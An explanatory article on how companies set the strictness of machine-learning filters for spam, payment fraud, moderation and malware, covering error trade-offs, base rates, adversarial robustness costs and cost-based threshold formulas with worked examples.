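# Security against lost business: how defenders of machine learning systems decide how strict to be

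## How a learned filter decides and the two ways it can be wrong

A learned filter is software that uses patterns in past examples to separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones. Companies run such filters wherever strangers can send them something, such as an email, a card payment, a login attempt or a question to a chatbot. A trained model scores each input by how likely it is to be malicious, and the filter blocks inputs that score above a threshold and lets the rest through. Someone at the company chooses the threshold, and much of the argument over how strict a defence should be is about that choice.

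Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of the company's machine learning course, describes a hypothetical spam model that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. The scores in this example are calibrated probabilities, meaning that nine in ten emails that score 0.9 are spam. Working systems often use coarser scales. According to Microsoft, Microsoft 365 treats a message with a "spam confidence level" of 5 or 6 as spam, and one with a level of 7, 8 or 9 as high-confidence spam. Both go to the junk folder unless an administrator picks a harsher action, such as quarantine or silent deletion.

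Stripe, which processes card payments for online sellers, lets each seller choose how strict its fraud filter, Radar, should be. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds. Its scores run from 0 to 99, and Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* lists three levels of strictness: "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue". When a seller changes the setting, Stripe uses the seller's last four months of payments to show how much fraud the new setting would be projected to block and how many payments it would let the seller accept.

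Different kinds of businesses use the same two steps. Email providers score messages, and payment companies score orders at checkout. Social networks score posts and accounts for breaches of their rules, advertising platforms score advertisers for signs of a scam, and sellers of AI models score prompts and answers for signs that a user wants help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. Being strict leads to different mistakes in each business. An email provider may send a job offer to the spam folder, for example, while an AI company may refuse to answer a paying customer's harmless question.

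### Wrongful blocks and missed attacks

A filter can be wrong in two ways. It can stop a legitimate input, which is a wrongful block (statisticians say "false positive"), or let a malicious one through, which is a missed attack (a "false negative"). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made some prominent wrongful blocks in the fall of 2026. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta had restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida on its platforms, and that it blamed errors in its systems each time.

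The wrongful-block rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the filter stops, and the missed-attack rate is the share of malicious inputs that it lets through. A filter can trivially bring the missed-attack rate to zero by stopping every input, or the wrongful-block rate to zero by stopping none. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on software that watches computers for break-ins, Axelsson (1999) gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

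One rate alone is therefore little help in judging a filter. Google advertises that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but a filter that blocked every message would block 100%. An older statement, *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* (Somanchi, 2015), is more informative because it covers both kinds of error. It reports that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder.

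Defences against DDoS attacks, which flood a service with junk traffic, have the same problem. Nokia's *Stopping DDoS is easy* describes a Microsoft 365 outage in which the countermeasure did more harm than the attack because it blocked a significant share of customers' traffic along with the flood. Nokia, which sells a competing kind of defence, says users of older products have accepted rates of 5 to 10% for both errors.

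### Why moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other

The two kinds of error trade off because some legitimate emails look like spam (a real bank does write about urgent problems with an account) and some spam looks like ordinary mail. Suppose that legitimate messages score 30 on average and malicious ones 60, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. Both kinds of message will then turn up at scores between the two averages. Wherever the threshold falls, the legitimate messages above it are wrongful blocks and the malicious ones below it are missed attacks. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it misses fewer attacks but wrongly blocks more legitimate messages.

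The table shows this calculation for four thresholds. The last column is for a better model that gives malicious messages an average score of 75 and scores legitimate ones as before.

| Threshold | Wrongful blocks (either model) | Missed attacks, first model | Missed attacks, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 45 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 50% | 15.9% |
| 75 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 50% |

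Each row gives a pair of error rates for each model. The pairs a model can reach as its threshold moves form its trade-off curve. Radar engineers drew the first curves of this kind in the Second World War. Their version, the "receiver operating characteristic" or ROC curve, plots the share of attacks caught against the share of false alarms. It holds the same information, since the share caught is one minus the share missed. A defender can also reach any point on the straight line between two thresholds by switching between them at random. Axelsson notes that an ROC curve with a dip in it therefore belongs to a poorly built detector.

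With the first model, a defender can reduce missed attacks only by accepting more wrongful blocks. The better model shifts the whole curve, so the defender can reduce either error without increasing the other. At a threshold of 60, missed attacks fall from 50% to 15.9% and wrongful blocks stay at 2.3%. If the defender instead raises the threshold to 75, missed attacks stay at 50% and wrongful blocks fall from 2.3% to 0.1%.

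Meta moved along its curve in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before removing a post. He called this a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent posts. Both predictions seem to have come true. In its first report after the change, Meta claimed half as many mistakes, while violent content, bullying and harassment rose on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The effect of the filter change is hard to isolate, because Meta also loosened some of its rules at about the same time. Meta said that the prevalence of most other kinds of forbidden content had hardly changed.

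A better model can also shift the whole curve, reducing both kinds of error at once. Spammers disguise words with look-alike letters and invisible characters, and Google (2023) gave Gmail's spam model a new way of turning text into numbers that handles such tricks better. Spam detection rose by 38% and wrongful blocks fell by 19.4%. A change of threshold could not have improved both. When only one figure is public, a reader cannot tell a better model from a stricter setting. In 2025 Stripe reported that a new model had raised its detection of card testing, the practice of trying out stolen card numbers to see which still work, by 64% at large businesses, but that figure doesn't show whether the model also blocked more honest buyers.

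Meta says that its newest AI moderators do better than human reviewers on both kinds of error, making 13% fewer mistakes and finding 10% more violations. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees describe systems that miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that they should leave up. Both accounts could be true, because the average over all posts can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

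### Why most blocked inputs can be legitimate

Error rates don't account for how common attacks are. The share of all inputs that are malicious, called the base rate, is often tiny. An email provider might receive 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Suppose its filter catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly stops 1% of the rest, which is far better than either model in the table. To reach those rates in the table's example, malicious messages would have to score about 100 on average.

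The filter catches 990 attacks and misses 10. It also stops 1% of 999,000 legitimate messages, which is 9,990. Of the 10,980 messages it blocks in a day, only about 9% are malicious. The general formula, with b for the base rate, d for the share of attacks caught and w for the wrongful-block rate, is

share of blocks that are malicious = bd / (bd + (1 − b)w).

When b is very small and w is not, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better detection hardly helps. A filter that caught all 1,000 attacks would still be right in only 9% of its blocks. Cutting the wrongful-block rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 50%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 91%. A change in the traffic can have as large an effect. If one message in ten were malicious, the original filter would be right in 92% of its blocks. Its trade-off curve would stay the same, because each error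 rate counts only one kind of message. A test on equal numbers of good and bad messages can therefore establish a filter's curve and still give a badly misleading idea of whom the filter will block in use.

Axelsson worked out this problem for intrusion detection in 1999. He assumed a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and the person on duty would soon stop looking. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. An automatic filter has no person on duty to stop responding to its alarms, so it keeps blocking, to the detriment of the people it blocks.

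Payment fraud has nearly the same base rate as the million-message example. Stripe's guide for sellers, *Payment fraud detection*, shows with the same calculation that if 0.1% of transactions are fraudulent and 1% are wrongly blocked, a seller turns away ten times as many honest customers as fraudsters. Stripe says that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that its own filter, Radar, wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate ones. Those figures imply that Radar stops roughly one honest buyer for every attempted fraud, so even if it caught every fraud, only about half of its blocks would be correct.

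Stripe's retired guidance for businesses that issue cards shows how the threshold affects a filter's results when fraud is rare. At the strictest of three settings, the tool caught 25–30% of fraud by volume, and 10–15% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent. At the most lenient, it caught only 10–15% of fraud, but 25–30% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent, so even this setting flagged more legitimate charges than fraudulent ones.

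At the largest scale, the two ways of counting can give opposite impressions of the same system. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in the third quarter of 2025 the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in twelve was a mistake. The figures cover different periods, but they are compatible because the first is a share of everything posted and the second is a share of what Meta took down. Even 0.1% can be a large number of posts, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

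Base rates also change, sometimes within hours. When thieves start testing stolen cards on a shop, a payment that would have been just odd the day before is probably fraudulent. Radar has a control that blocks more medium- and high-risk payments while a seller is under attack, then returns to the usual threshold.

### Inputs that change to get past the filter

A spam filter differs from software that picks out a rare type of cloud in photographs, an example Google uses for lopsided data, because spammers and fraudsters study the filter and make their inputs resemble legitimate ones. This pushes the malicious bell curve towards the legitimate one and widens the overlap. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A trade-off curve measured on last month's attacks therefore tends to overstate how well the filter works now. Legitimate senders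 have little reason to change their habits, so the wrongful-block rate may hold steady while the rate of missed attacks rises. The company can be slow to notice. In card payments, weeks may pass before a customer disputes a charge and the seller learns that the filter missed a fraudulent payment.

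## Why security usually costs business

A company that refused every email, order or user would never miss an attack, but it would have no business left. A company with milder settings still loses some business, which is why people often argue that companies should knowingly let some attacks through.

### The argument for tolerating some attacks

Stricter security usually loses business because some malicious inputs look the same as legitimate ones. A thief who buys shoes with a stolen card can enter the same name, address and card number as the owner would, so past some point the shop's fraud filter can catch more thieves only by turning away more honest buyers. The shop loses the shoes when it misses a thief and the profit on a sale when it turns away an honest buyer. It should therefore make the filter stricter only while the fraud this prevents is worth more than the profit it loses,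 which usually means letting some thieves through.

That last step depends on the trade-off getting worse as the filter gets stricter. In the first model from the previous section, legitimate messages score 30 on average and malicious messages score 60. For that model, the table shows what the defender gains and loses with each cut in the threshold.

| Change of threshold | Further attacks stopped | Further legitimate messages blocked |
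|---|---|---|
| 60 to 45 | 34.1% | 13.6% |
| 45 to 30 | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 30 to 15 | 2.1% | 34.1% |
| 15 to 0 | 0.1% | 13.6% |

The cut from 60 to 45 stops a third of all attacks and blocks about one legitimate message in seven. The cut from 15 to 0 blocks just as many legitimate messages but stops almost no attacks. At the email provider described earlier, which receives 1,000 attacks among a million messages a day, this second cut would stop about one more attack and block about 136,000 more legitimate messages. It would be justified only if a missed attack cost about 100,000 times as much as a wrongful block.

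In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie argues that a company that tolerates a little more fraud can often make enough extra sales to pay for it. The fraud in question is payments with stolen cards, which cost the world something like $10 billion to $20 billion a year. McKenzie says a fraud director's target of zero losses would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing.

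In McKenzie's examples, measures that keep out thieves also keep out customers. A shop that required a handshake before each sale would shut out foreign fraud gangs, but also every customer who lived too far away to visit. A shop that vetted sneaker buyers as thoroughly as employers vet accountants would lose almost no sneakers to fraud, but would sell very few. McKenzie argues that, for the same reason, governments should accept some cheating on taxes and benefits.

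The right amount of fraud depends on a company's profit margins, among other things. McKenzie concedes that some companies take risks with other people's money. The essay gives a good reason to reject zero fraud as a target, but no reason to think that any particular company has the right amount.

### What a stricter filter costs

The most direct harm from strictness is a lost message or sale. Merchants call a wrongly declined order a "customer insult", and an insulted buyer may not come back. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online merchants. A larger share of them reported higher rates of customer insults than in the previous year's survey, and fraud rose from 3.0% to 3.5% of orders. Changing the threshold alone could not explain both rises, so something else may have changed, such as the number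 or skill of fraudsters. The comparison is rough because the newer survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America.

A defence can also put off customers it never blocks. Online shops ask for a billing address partly to check for fraud, but according to McKenzie, removing fields from a checkout form almost always raises the share of visitors who buy. If a shop makes buyers open an account, it gains a history to judge them by next time, but it loses some people who would have bought as guests.

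Security also takes staff time and delays orders. Merchants in Visa's survey check 21% of orders by hand on average, down from 25% in 2024. Sellers of goods that thieves can easily resell, such as game consoles, may hold every first-time order until an employee has spoken to the buyer. Merchants seem increasingly reluctant to pay for such work. In the survey, 29% named lower operating costs as their main aim in managing fraud, up from 10% in 2024, while the share that put reducing fraud first fell.

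Defenders also have to pay for computing. Gmail scans attachments for malware, but running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*). Google therefore runs a quick check first. A small model called Magika then identifies the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a scanner that specialises in that type.

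Some of these costs don't depend on the threshold. A lower threshold means more lost sales and more orders to check by hand, but asking every buyer for a billing address or scanning every file costs a shop the same at any threshold. Costs like these affect whether a defence is worth using at all.

### Accuracy lost by hardening a model

A company can also lose accuracy by making its model harder to fool. Attackers can often get past a model with small changes to an input, such as altering a few bytes in a file that still works. Developers usually respond with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly search for the changes that most mislead the model and train it to classify the altered examples correctly. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y), the model's error on an input x whose correct label is y. Adversarial training minimises the average of the largest error L(x +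 δ, y) that an attacker could cause with a permitted change δ.

A model hardened against attack usually does worse on unaltered inputs. Magika classified 99% of ordinary files correctly after normal training. When Nasr and colleagues trained it to withstand changes of up to 10 bytes, its accuracy fell to 97%, and when they trained it to withstand up to 15, its accuracy fell below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time. The researchers did not pursue the method, because at Gmail's scale even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users.

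Hardening a model can weaken security as well as lose business. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, points out that a model hardened against disguised malware may become worse at finding ordinary malware, so the developer has to choose which kind of attack to miss. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that stronger adversarial training lowered the share of unaltered malware that the detectors caught. One variant also took 3.2 times as long to prepare.

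Some defences need less computation than adversarial training but give up some protection. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes one that needs 1.76 times the normal amount of computation, less than a fifth of what adversarial training needs. It caught slightly more malware than adversarial training (93.0% against 91.8%), but attacks designed to fool it succeeded more often (34.4% of the time against 28.6%).

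Guaranteeing security against an attack also has a drawback. Attackers can hide a malicious app by adding harmless code until the suspicious parts no longer stand out. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector for Android apps whose score can never fall when an attacker adds something. The model rates every feature of an app, such as a permission it requests, on 200 scales and keeps only the highest rating on each scale. It then adds these up with weights that are never negative. Adding a feature cannot lower the highest rating on any scale, so it cannot lower the score.

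The drawback is that an honest app's harmless features no longer count in its favour. Herzog and colleagues tested the detectors on 30 months of apps from Google's app store, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps found with the share of alarms that are correct. MalSets scored 38.4 out of 100, and a version without the guarantee scored 48.1. An attacker who knew that version's inner workings could make it miss about 96% of the malware it had caught, whereas none of the five kinds of attack tested got past MalSets. Better design had already reduced the loss in F1 score, since MalSets scored slightly higher than an older detector with no guarantee (37.5). The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who removes or scrambles code may still succeed.

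### Whether that loss is inherent

Researchers have argued since 2018 over whether better methods could eliminate this loss of accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that no method could do so in an artificial example. In that example, a model has to guess whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue matches the label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to reverse it. Each weak clue is a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η when the label is +1 or −η when it is −1, where η is very small.

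One weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of d of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the average's expected value, η, is 3/√d, it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 2η, which is still a tiny change, can move that expected value from η to −η, so the average has the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The most accurate model on ordinary inputs therefore relies on the clues that an attacker can reverse.

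In general, if the strong clue has reliability p, a model with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs can be right about at most ep/(1 − p) of attacked ones. With p at 0.95, the limit is 19e. A model that is right about 99% of ordinary inputs can therefore be right about at most 19% of attacked ones, and at 96% the limit is 76%. A model that uses only the strong clue is right about 95% of both ordinary and attacked inputs. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the data themselves.

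Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that a classifier of real images can in principle be both accurate and robust. They measured the distance between pictures of different classes in four standard collections. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the nearest picture of another class was at least three times as far away as the largest change that researchers usually allow an attacker. They then proved that if classes lie at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists that no change smaller than r can fool. It picks the nearest class, which is always the right one because an input that has moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other.

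Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off was "not intrinsic" and blamed training methods, but the methods they tested still reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an ordinary model was right about 93.8% of unaltered pictures and none of the attacked ones. One of the most robust models was right about 84.5% of unaltered pictures and 48.6% of attacked ones. If every error matters equally, the robust model would be right more often overall only if attackers altered more than about one picture in six. In Hoffman's hypothetical example, a developer might sensibly prefer a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles to one that is harder to fool but crashes ten times as often, unless attacks are likely.

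More recent measurements still show a loss of accuracy, but a smaller one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The hardened models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the pictures and the kind of attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average accuracy of newly published hardened models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, the latest year in the comparison, when the best ordinary model reached 91%. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium, while a loss of 10 could make a model unusable.

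Some of the loss seems to come from training methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that making weaker changes to training pictures near the boundary between two classes improved the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures and hardly affected its resistance to attack. The idea of an inherent conflict persists, though, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites Tsipras and colleagues among the explanations for the trade-off.

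The pessimists have the better case for spam and fraud. Fraudsters try to look like honest customers, which makes them harder to tell apart than cats and dogs in photographs. Malware authors can also make large changes to a program, as long as it still runs. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that tidy benchmarks could give a false sense of security, and named detecting criminal activity as a harder problem.

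### Better models, grave losses and trust

A more accurate model loses less legitimate business for the same level of security. Google says in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* that its systems caught over 99% of rule-breaking ads in 2025 before they ran, and that it cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%. According to the trade site PPC Land, total suspensions fell from 39.2 million in 2024 to 24.9 million in 2025, which Google attributes to greater precision. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an 80% cut in wrongful suspensions would account for the entire drop only if nearly half of all suspensions in 2024 had been mistakes.

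A company with a much better model must still choose a threshold, and the model's advantage may shrink as attackers respond. Google says that scammers now use generative AI to produce deceptive ads at scale. Hoffman notes that attackers can probe a defence repeatedly, and that an input that fools one model will often fool others trained for the same task. Attackers also have more reason to improve their disguises when a new model starts to cost them money.

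The argument for tolerating attacks also assumes that the company can put a price on each error and average over many of them. This is reasonable for a shop that loses a few pairs of shoes a week, but much less so for losses that could bankrupt the company or kill people. Later sales cannot make up for such losses, and there may be too few past cases to estimate an average. A company that faces them can instead set a hard limit on missed attacks, then block as few legitimate inputs as that limit allows.

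A ceiling on missed attacks can cost a company a lot of business. To miss no more than 2.3% of attacks, a company using the model in the table would have to block half of all legitimate messages, and even with the better model from the previous section it would have to block 15.9%. The company still has to weigh costs when it picks the ceiling, since choosing 2.3% over 0.1% implies that stopping the additional attacks is not worth the extra lost business. Hoffman recommends that organisations fix thresholds for critical security settings and back up learned filters with safeguards that do not use machine learning. With such a backup, the filter does not have to meet the ceiling on its own.

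Security can also bring in business. People abandon inboxes full of spam and marketplaces full of fakes, and Google says that checking advertisers' identities builds trust in the ads people see. A company with a very lax filter may gain customers by tightening it, until the next step would lose as much business through wrongful blocks as it gained through trust. A company already at its most profitable setting has reached that point, so any extra security from the same filter will cost it money.

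### Strictness and spending

Choosing a threshold is different from deciding how much to spend on defence. A company that lowers its threshold loses business and moves along its existing trade-off curve, while one that buys a better model or hires more reviewers spends cash and may shift the curve. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of the spending decision in 2002. Suppose that a breach would cost a company L, and that its probability is v if the company spends nothing more on security and S(z) if it spends z. The net benefit of spending z is (v − S(z))L − z, which is greatest when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If each dollar prevents less than the one before, the company should stop while some risk remains. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected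 loss vL. A company with a 10% chance of losing $10 million should then spend at most about $370,000. Later researchers found other plausible forms of S for which the limit is higher, so the 37% limit does not always hold. The model has no term for customers turned away, so a company cannot use it to choose a threshold.

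## How to set the threshold from the price of each error

A company can work out its best threshold if it knows how likely each input is to be malicious and what each kind of error costs. Suppose a spam filter estimates that a message has a probability p of being spam. If the filter blocks the message, the chance of a wrongful block is 1 − p. If it delivers the message, the chance of a missed attack is p. Let a missed attack cost 1 and a wrongful block cost λ (the Greek letter lambda), so that λ is the cost of a wrongful block divided by the cost of a missed attack. Blocking then costs (1 − p)λ on average and delivering costs p, so blocking is cheaper when

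p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the best threshold for a calibrated score. If the two errors are equally bad, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If losing a real message is as bad as receiving nine spam messages, λ is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. A bank that loses 20 times as much from a missed fraud as from a wrongly refused payment has a λ of 0.05, so it should refuse any payment that is more than 4.8% likely to be fraudulent. About 95% of the payments just above that limit will be honest.

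The base rate does not appear in the formula because it already affects p.

### Elkan's cost matrix

The simple rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version that starts from a table of four costs, called a cost matrix. In the symbols below, the first digit is the decision (1 for block) and the second is the truth (1 for malicious).

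| Decision | Input is legitimate | Input is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | c₀₀ | c₀₁ (missed attack) |
| Block | c₁₀ (wrongful block) | c₁₁ |

The best threshold is

(c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁).

Each difference is the extra cost of getting one kind of input wrong. Dividing the first difference, c₁₀ − c₀₀, by the second, c₀₁ − c₁₁, gives λ, and the formula becomes λ/(1 + λ) again. A company therefore needs only this ratio to set its threshold, even though the matrix has four entries.

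A cost matrix makes economic sense only if each mistake costs more than the correct decision for the same input, so c₁₀ must exceed c₀₀ and c₀₁ must exceed c₁₁. If only the first condition fails, stopping a legitimate input is no worse than accepting it, and the company should block everything. If only the second fails, it should let everything through.

The four costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan's example of a cost matrix that breaks this rule came with a widely used set of German loan applications. It set the cost of refusing a good borrower at 1, the cost of lending to a bad one at 5, and the cost of either correct decision at 0. But a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. Suppose the bank makes one good loan and one bad loan, and refuses one good borrower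 and one bad one. It gains 1 from the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a total of −4. Four good loans would have brought in 4, which is 8 more. Under the faulty matrix, the difference is only 6, because the first group costs 6 and the second costs 0.

The mistake happens to leave the threshold unchanged. The correct costs are 0 for a refusal, −1 for a good loan and 5 for a bad loan. With either these costs or the faulty matrix, the bank should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting. A bank that counted the profit from a good loan twice, as a gain of 1 when it lends and a cost of 1 when it refuses, would get a threshold of two in seven and make too many bad loans. To avoid such errors, Elkan recommends listing benefits, positive or negative, measured from the company's position before it decides.

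Costs can also differ from one input to the next. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a thief is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a payment of x dollars earns 2% of x if it is honest and loses all of x if it is fraudulent. The formula gives a threshold for the probability of fraud of about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for a $100 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment, so the card company should refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be honest.

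### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule compares a cost with a probability, so it can go badly wrong if a filter's scores are not probabilities. In the earlier bell-curve example, where legitimate messages score 30 on average and malicious ones 60, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance that the message is malicious. To find the odds that it is, a developer can first calculate how many times more common a score s is among malicious messages than among legitimate ones, which is e^((s − 45)/7.5). Multiplying this by the overall odds that an incoming message is malicious gives the odds for a message with that score.

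A message that scores 60 has a 45% chance of being malicious if one message in ten is malicious, but a 0.7% chance if one in a thousand is. The table applies the threshold rule to the one-in-ten case.

| λ | Threshold as a probability | Threshold as a score | Attacks caught | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 78 | 12% | 0.07% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 113 | 0.02% | almost none |

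With λ at 999, this model is nearly useless, because hardly any message looks suspicious enough to block.

A calibrated model stops being calibrated when the base rate changes. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious examples, and a score of 0.9 from such a model means odds of 9 to 1 only where half of all inputs are malicious. Elkan derived a correction that multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds and divides them by the old ones. Where one input in a thousand is malicious, the score of 0.9 becomes a probability of only 0.9%. Conversely, if a wave of card testing raises the share of fraud at a shop from 0.1% to 1%, a payment that was 5% likely to be fraudulent becomes 35% likely. The correction assumes that the new frauds resemble the old ones, and attackers have good reason to make them different.

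Some developers account for costs by changing the training data instead of the threshold. Elkan proved that if a learning method normally uses a threshold of 0.5, multiplying the number of legitimate training examples by λ gives the effect of a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). But Elkan argued that changing the training data this way has little effect on two common types of model, and recommended training on the unaltered data and then applying the calculated threshold.

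Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a company that helps develop the machine learning software scikit-learn, tests the rule on 284,807 card payments from two days, of which 492 were fraudulent. The tutorial assumes that the card operator earns 2% on an honest payment, loses the full amount plus €20 on a fraud, and loses €10 when it refuses an honest customer. Under these assumptions, the best threshold falls from about 33% for the smallest payments to about 2% for the largest. Half the payments served to train the model and half to test it, with these results:

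| Policy | Profit on the test half |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | €216,525 |
| Refuse above 0.5 | €235,235 |
| Elkan's threshold for each payment | €237,032 |
| Elkan's threshold for each payment, after recalibrating the scores | €238,588 |
| One threshold (0.03) found by trial and error | €238,123 |
| Know in advance which payments are fraudulent | €251,032 |

Most of the gain came from having a model at all, and a better threshold added at most about €3,400. Elkan's formula did worse than trial and error until Probabl recalibrated the scores. The test half contained only 246 frauds, so the ranking of the best policies could easily change with more data. Trial and error has the practical advantage of needing only past cases with known outcomes, not calibrated scores.

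### How email filters adopted the rule

In the 1990s, most spam filters were lists of hand-written rules that gave a yes or a no. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), argued that a filter should instead estimate the probability that a message is junk, because losing a real message is usually much worse than seeing junk. So they blocked a message only if the filter estimated that probability at above 99.9%.

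Their filter was a naive Bayes model, which learns how often each feature of a message appears in junk and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence as if the features were independent. The features included words, phrases such as "only $", and facts such as whether the message came from a university address. Spam words tend to appear together, so the model counts much of the same evidence several times. According to Elkan, naive Bayes probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank inputs in the right order. Sahami and colleagues also doubted that the probabilities were accurate, but after examining them closely, they judged that 99.9% was still a reasonable threshold.

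They then trained the filter on a year of one user's mail and tested it on the following week's 222 messages. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. If the scores had been calibrated, fewer than one in a thousand blocked messages should have been legitimate, but 3 of 39 were. The researchers still considered the filter practical because the three lost messages hardly mattered. One was spam that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...", and the other two were stories from a news service.

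Two years later, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues in Athens tested the method more thoroughly in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They pointed out that a threshold of 0.999 corresponds to a λ of 999, and that the right λ depends on what happens to blocked mail. They considered 999 reasonable if the filter deletes messages. If it instead returns a message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, a wrongful block only makes the sender do some extra work, so they suggested a λ of 9. A λ of 1 would suit a recipient who did not care about that extra work. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, also used a λ of 1 for a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the inbox.

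To compare a filter with having no filter, the researchers defined the total cost ratio:

total cost ratio = spam messages / (λ × wrongful blocks + missed spam).

The numerator is the cost of having no filter, since every spam message then gets through at a cost of 1. The denominator is the cost of the filter's errors. A ratio of 5 means that the filter cuts the cost to a fifth, and a ratio below 1 means that the user would be better off without it. In its week of real use, the filter of Sahami and colleagues fell far below 1. With λ at 999, its ratio was 45/(999 × 3 + 9), or 0.015. It was worth using only if blocking a legitimate message cost less than missing 12 spam messages, which may well have been true of the three legitimate messages it blocked.

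Androutsopoulos and colleagues first used 2,893 messages, of which 2,412 came from a mailing list for linguists and 481 were spam that one of them had received. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues repeated the test on 1,099 personal messages, of which 481 were spam. They left out most mail from regular correspondents, assuming that an address book would let it through anyway. They also tested the 58 keyword rules that came with Microsoft's Outlook 2000. The table gives the best total cost ratio in each case.

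| λ | Threshold | Naive Bayes, mailing list | Naive Bayes, personal mail | Outlook rules, personal mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.66 | 4.95 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 2.86 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

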